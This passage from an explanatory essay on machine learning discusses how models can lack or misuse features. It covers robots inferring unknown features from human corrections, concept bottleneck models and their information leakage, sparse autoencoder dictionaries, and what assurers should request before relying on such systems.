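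The method failed when the person started in a different position. Some movements that kept the cup away from the person's body now also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short route past the laptop, and those demonstrations again produced low confidence. When the robot used all twelve demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, though it still rated the laptop as a slightly more likely explanation than the others. Varied demonstrations can therefore expose a stand-in feature, but a single demonstration may not.

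The robot can also mistake a person's clumsy demonstration for a sign that it lacks a feature. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured moving it down at once and keeping it there. The preference was not clear from one demonstration, but it was from all twelve together.

For corrections during a movement, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the person's push *u* with the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

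$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose a push of 3 units straight down would have brought the cup as close to the table as the actual push did. If the person pushed with 3.1 units, the difference between the squares of the two pushes is 0.61. If the person pushed with 5 units, mostly sideways, the difference is 16 and the estimate is about 26 times lower. In that case, the person was probably trying to change something other than the cup's distance to the table.

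Bobu and colleagues first checked this estimate on pushes from twelve more people. The estimate was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting. They then had twelve participants correct the robot while it learned. The robot knew the relevant feature in only two of the four tasks. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones than the usual method did. When the robot knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly.

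Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That is to be expected, because ignoring a correction it cannot explain keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

These were small studies of simple movements, and ten of the twelve participants in the final one had a technical background. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from an error in its model of human behaviour. Bobu and colleagues think the main limitation is that a robot with many features may explain almost any single demonstration with some combination of them. It then needs much more varied input to rule out every wrong explanation.

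### Omissions that leave no trace

Training data cannot reveal that a feature is missing if the data would have been the same whether or not that feature mattered. This happens when the feature never varied in training, as when every asthmatic received intensive care. It also happens when a recorded feature always varied together with the missing one, when the labels were assigned without considering the missing feature, or when the feature begins to matter only after training.

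Suppose a factory wants to replace its pressure test for glass bottles with a camera. It photographs thousands of bottles and labels each one "sound" or "leaking" according to the pressure test. A faulty mould has given every brown bottle a crack too fine for the camera to see, while every green bottle is sound, so a program trained on these photographs learns to reject brown bottles.

No two examples contradict each other, and the rule classifies every held-out bottle correctly. If someone repairs the brown mould and the green one develops the same fault, the program will reject sound brown bottles and pass leaking green ones. A novelty detector won't flag the new photographs, because they look just like the old ones, and an ensemble of networks that all rely on colour will all give the same wrong answers.

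If the missing feature had varied independently of colour, some brown bottles would have passed the pressure test and some green ones would have failed it. The program would have made training errors that no rule based on colour could remove, and someone might have investigated them. Because colour matched cracks perfectly, the factory can discover the omission only by collecting different data. It could make sound brown bottles before installing the camera, if someone thought to question the role of colour. Otherwise it could keep pressure-testing a random sample of bottles, but this would reveal the problem only after the program had started to make mistakes.

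## Is a vocabulary that people can read safer to rely on?

The program at the bottle factory rejected brown bottles, but nobody could read that rule in its weights. If the program had printed the rule, an engineer might have asked what colour has to do with leaks. Doctors caught the pneumonia rule about asthma by reading it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read, such as short lists of rules. She rejects the common alternative of keeping an unreadable model and training a second, simpler one to explain it. If the second model agreed with the first in every respect, nobody would need the first. If it agrees in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%. Even where the two models agree, they may use different features.

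Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet she reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. If clerks mistype 1% of 130 entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas the omission would be obvious if the model were three printed rules.

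Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and then correcting the data improved it significantly. This is good evidence about tables whose columns already mean something to people, but weaker evidence about photographs, where the primitives are individual pixels and a rule about them would mean nothing to a reader.

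Rocha and colleagues defend readable vocabularies against the objection that whoever writes the list of primitives builds in the answer. They argue that every learner has a prior, which here means roughly an inductive bias. People can read a declared vocabulary, dispute a term and replace it. A network's prior is spread across its architecture, initial weights, training method and stopping point, so there is no single list to dispute.

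They see another advantage in programs that reason with explicit rules. Such a program stops when it lacks a fact that a rule requires, and its user can find out which fact is missing, whereas a network gives an answer for any input. But the rule-based program also stops when a reasonable guess would have been right.

This safeguard works for missing facts but not for missing terms. The search program that lacked sine gave no warning that the term was missing. Uber's software had no goal to assign to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although its engineers could read the goals it had. People can find an omission more easily when the vocabulary is declared, but only if they look for it.

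### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought readable terms to image recognition. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages:

$$\hat y=f(g(x)).$$

The first part, *g*, scores a picture *x* on each concept in a list that people wrote, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space" for a knee X-ray. The second part, *f*, predicts the answer from those scores alone. People have to label the training pictures with the concepts as well as the answers.

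A user can correct a concept while the system is running. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she changes that score to "absent", and *f* recalculates the severity of the arthritis. She can also change a score to see how much the prediction depends on it.

On knee X-rays graded from 0 to 3, the original model had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes, it misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the model's typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels in the dataset, so the experiment did not test how well doctors would use the system.

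Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the concept model 48.2%. Different species often share attributes such as wing colour, so the concept model was trained on each attribute against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to bring the same benefit.

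The advantage can be much larger when the list is complete. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained models to check pictures of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, so 27 concepts determine whether it is valid. The models could pass uncertain boards to a person but had to aim for 99% accuracy on the rest. The concept model decided about 80% of the boards itself, while an ordinary network decided less than 3%.

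### Scores that contain more than the concept

Suppose a concept model has to tell cats from foxes, and its only concept is "pointed ears". Both animals have them, so the concept cannot separate the two. But if *g*, which scores the concept, and *f*, which predicts the animal from that score, are trained together, *g* may learn to give cats a score of 0.99 and foxes 0.90. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept predictions are perfect, yet *f* can separate the animals with a cut-off at 0.95. If a user then confirms that a fox has pointed ears by setting the score to 1, the model classifies it as a cat.

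This is called leakage, meaning that the score contains information its name does not describe. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. In the example, the true concept is always "yes", so with equal numbers of cats and foxes, the best accuracy achievable from it is 50%. A model that classifies every animal correctly therefore has 50 percentage points of leakage.

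High accuracy therefore does not show that the names mean anything. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves this for the extreme case of random concepts. If a network describes each picture by *d* numbers whose weighted sums can separate the classes, then a number of random concepts proportional to *d* will very probably preserve the separation. Someone could give those concepts any names without affecting the accuracy.

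Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not penalise the score for containing anything else. They add a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_j (z_j-3s_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the score for concept *j* before the model converts it to a probability, and $s_j$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The penalty pulls all pictures with pointed ears towards the same score, so the gap between cats and foxes shrinks.

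To test the penalty, they left relevant attributes off the concept lists. They measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about the missing attributes, beyond what the true concepts already did. The last two columns of the table give the amount of this leaked information.

| Pictures | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, concept model | Accuracy, strictest penalty | Leaked, concept model | Leaked, strictest penalty |
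|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Animals and vehicles | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Birds | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Mammals | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

In the first row, which is the clearest case, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size, which give almost no information about shape. It was always right with the leak open, but with the leak closed it did little better than guessing among four shapes.

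In the other rows, the concept model roughly matches the ordinary network, so the accuracy gap of 2020 has closed on these tests. Removing as much of the leaked information as possible puts the concept model two to four points behind again. A milder penalty kept accuracy on birds at 77.4% and reduced the leaked information to 2.8%, but that figure varied by about a point between runs. On the animals and vehicles, even the strictest penalty removed very little leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is still difficult for varied pictures.

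*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also limits the information in each score and reports less leakage on the bird photographs. The models' accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters corrected one group of concepts after another.

### When the concept list is incomplete

A user can correct only the concepts on the list. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of fictional robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. One relevant part is the foot, which is either pointed or flat. Each shape has five varieties, but the training pictures contained only six of the ten.

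One model had a concept for whether the foot was pointed. Another had a separate concept for each of the six varieties annotators would have seen in the training pictures. The table gives each model's accuracy after someone had corrected all of its concepts.

| Concepts for feet | Familiar feet | New feet |
|---|---|---|
| pointed or flat | 93% | 91% |
| six separate varieties | 92% | 77% |

For a robot with a new kind of foot, all six variety concepts are correctly "no", whether the foot is pointed or flat, so the vocabulary is inadequate for new feet even though it was adequate for every foot in the training pictures. Across all the test robots, the second model was about two points less accurate than an ordinary network, even with every concept corrected.

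Three newer designs let information bypass the list, but none of them beat the ordinary network either. One of them recorded the shape of unfamiliar feet in its internal values. A small classifier trained on those values for robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the shape 99% of the time. When the classifier was trained on familiar feet instead, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones was between 30% and 90%. The design therefore recorded unfamiliar shapes in a form that a model trained on familiar feet could not use reliably.

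Writing the list by machine can save labour, but in these tests it meant that corrections lowered accuracy. In one version, an image model labelled the concepts for the training pictures. The resulting concept model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when someone replaced every concept with its true value. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each score to the model's own "yes" or "no". This changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on leakage.

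*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed values that *f* could use raised this to 73.3%, while the concept predictions stayed about as accurate. The two models also gave the greatest weight to nearly the same concepts. On this view, an explanation that covers part of a decision is still useful, and restricting the model to the listed concepts would make it much less accurate without making the list more complete.

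This kind of leakage is supposed to be benign provided that the unnamed values contain whatever the picture reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own score. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by also training the model to answer correctly when every concept score is set to its true value.

In practice, however, a user with fifty concepts will correct two or three. Suppose *f* adds two scores, one 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low. The errors cancel, so correcting only one makes the total wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions.

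They also tested models that had 50 of the 312 bird attributes and some unnamed values. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's method, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average. But when they corrected the attributes one at a time in random orders, the model's average error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. An additional penalty for corrections that make things worse reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

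These percentages count even tiny increases, and most were small, so the harm in this test was common but slight. Using the penalty in training also cut the average size of the worst increase by over 90%. Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the list was less complete, which is a problem for a design meant for incomplete lists. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make corrections less reliable when conditions change and may help a model learn shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general. This is a fair defence of concept models against other networks, but it does little to reassure a user who wants the concept list as a safeguard in unfamiliar cases.

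### Reading a vocabulary out of a trained network

Most networks have no concept list, so researchers have tried to extract one after training with a sparse autoencoder. They record the network's internal values at one layer, which form a list *a* of *d* numbers for each token. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the method assumes that

$$a\approx Dz+b,$$

where *D* is a dictionary of *m* candidate features, with *m* much larger than *d*, *z* gives the strength of each feature, and *b* is a constant. Nearly all the strengths should be zero for any one token. Training adjusts the dictionary, and an encoder that calculates *z*, so that a few features are enough to reconstruct *a* closely. People or a language model then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name.

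The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many the researchers allow. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared feature dictionaries of different sizes. Some features in a larger dictionary resembled those in a smaller one, while others were new. A second autoencoder could break features into simpler parts, such as splitting one for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper concludes that larger dictionaries are unlikely to lead to one correct set of features for every purpose, and that the choice of size is subjective. The network may still be able to make a distinction that is missing from a dictionary.

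To test whether a network's internal values contain some piece of information, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the information from those values. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes built from the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of about 131,000 entries. In eight tasks, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary probes handled these changes better overall than those built from named features. A team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result that year for detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

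Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these tests measure the wrong ability. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts and much less so for detecting known ones. Training a probe requires a name for the concept and labelled examples of it. Staff at the bottle factory would have trained a probe for "brown" only if they already suspected colour, but a sparse autoencoder might have shown them a feature for brown glass that was active whenever the program rejected a bottle.

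As a further defence, Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper cites work in which researchers made targeted changes to a language model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature, a method that does not require a complete dictionary.

Both replies are reasonable, and neither conflicts with the results on shifted data. They support using a dictionary to find questions worth testing, but not treating it as a complete list of what the network can distinguish. This is because the dictionary only approximately reconstructs *a*, and the network still computes with *a* itself, including whatever the dictionary leaves out.

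### What to ask for before relying on a system

Someone such as a hospital's safety officer has to judge whether a system is fit for a particular use. That judgement would be easier with a list of what the system can distinguish, a description of the conditions it was designed for, and the names of the people who may change the list. How much of this a developer can supply depends on the kind of system.

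For a short set of rules, the list can be complete. The assurer can ask how each term is defined, for example whether "past crimes" includes arrests that did not lead to a conviction. The assurer can also ask for pairs of cases that the rules treat as identical. Under the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, two defendants of the same age with the same record get the same prediction, even if one is charged with shoplifting and the other with murder. The developer should also state where and when the training data were collected, since a rule that worked in one state may not work in another.

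Readable names alone do not show that a concept model is safe to rely on. The developer can round every concept score to "yes" or "no" and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls sharply, the model relies on information that is not in the list of concepts. If unnamed values bypass the list, the assurer needs to know how accurate the model is without them. Tests of corrections should cover the few concepts that users will check, in the order they will check them. The description of conditions should list which varieties of each concept appeared in training, because "pointed foot" may have been tested on only three kinds of pointed foot.

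Permission to correct a concept in one case should be separate from permission to change the list of concepts or the rule that uses them. Skirzyński and colleagues give an example in which a plausible change to a robot model made corrections less useful. The model detected knees no better than chance, and both types of robot could have them, so a developer might reasonably have prevented the model from counting knees as evidence against one type. With this restriction, accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy before corrections improved. But knees did matter, and users needed to correct that concept most often. Correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one or two points with the restriction, compared with about eight without it. Anyone who changes the list or the rule should therefore repeat the tests with corrections.

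Nobody can list every distinction an ordinary network makes, but a developer can record which ones somebody has tested, using pairs of cases that differ in one respect and need different answers. Features from a sparse autoencoder can suggest more pairs, as long as the record states the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Retraining can change which distinctions the network makes without anyone editing a list, so anyone allowed to retrain it is also allowed to change its vocabulary, and the tests need repeating after each retraining.

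The developer can still state what the inputs record, which limits what any network can distinguish. For the bottle factory, this would include the width of the finest crack the camera can show. An engineer who compared that with the width of the finest crack that leaks would have known, before anyone trained the program, that the camera could not replace the pressure test.
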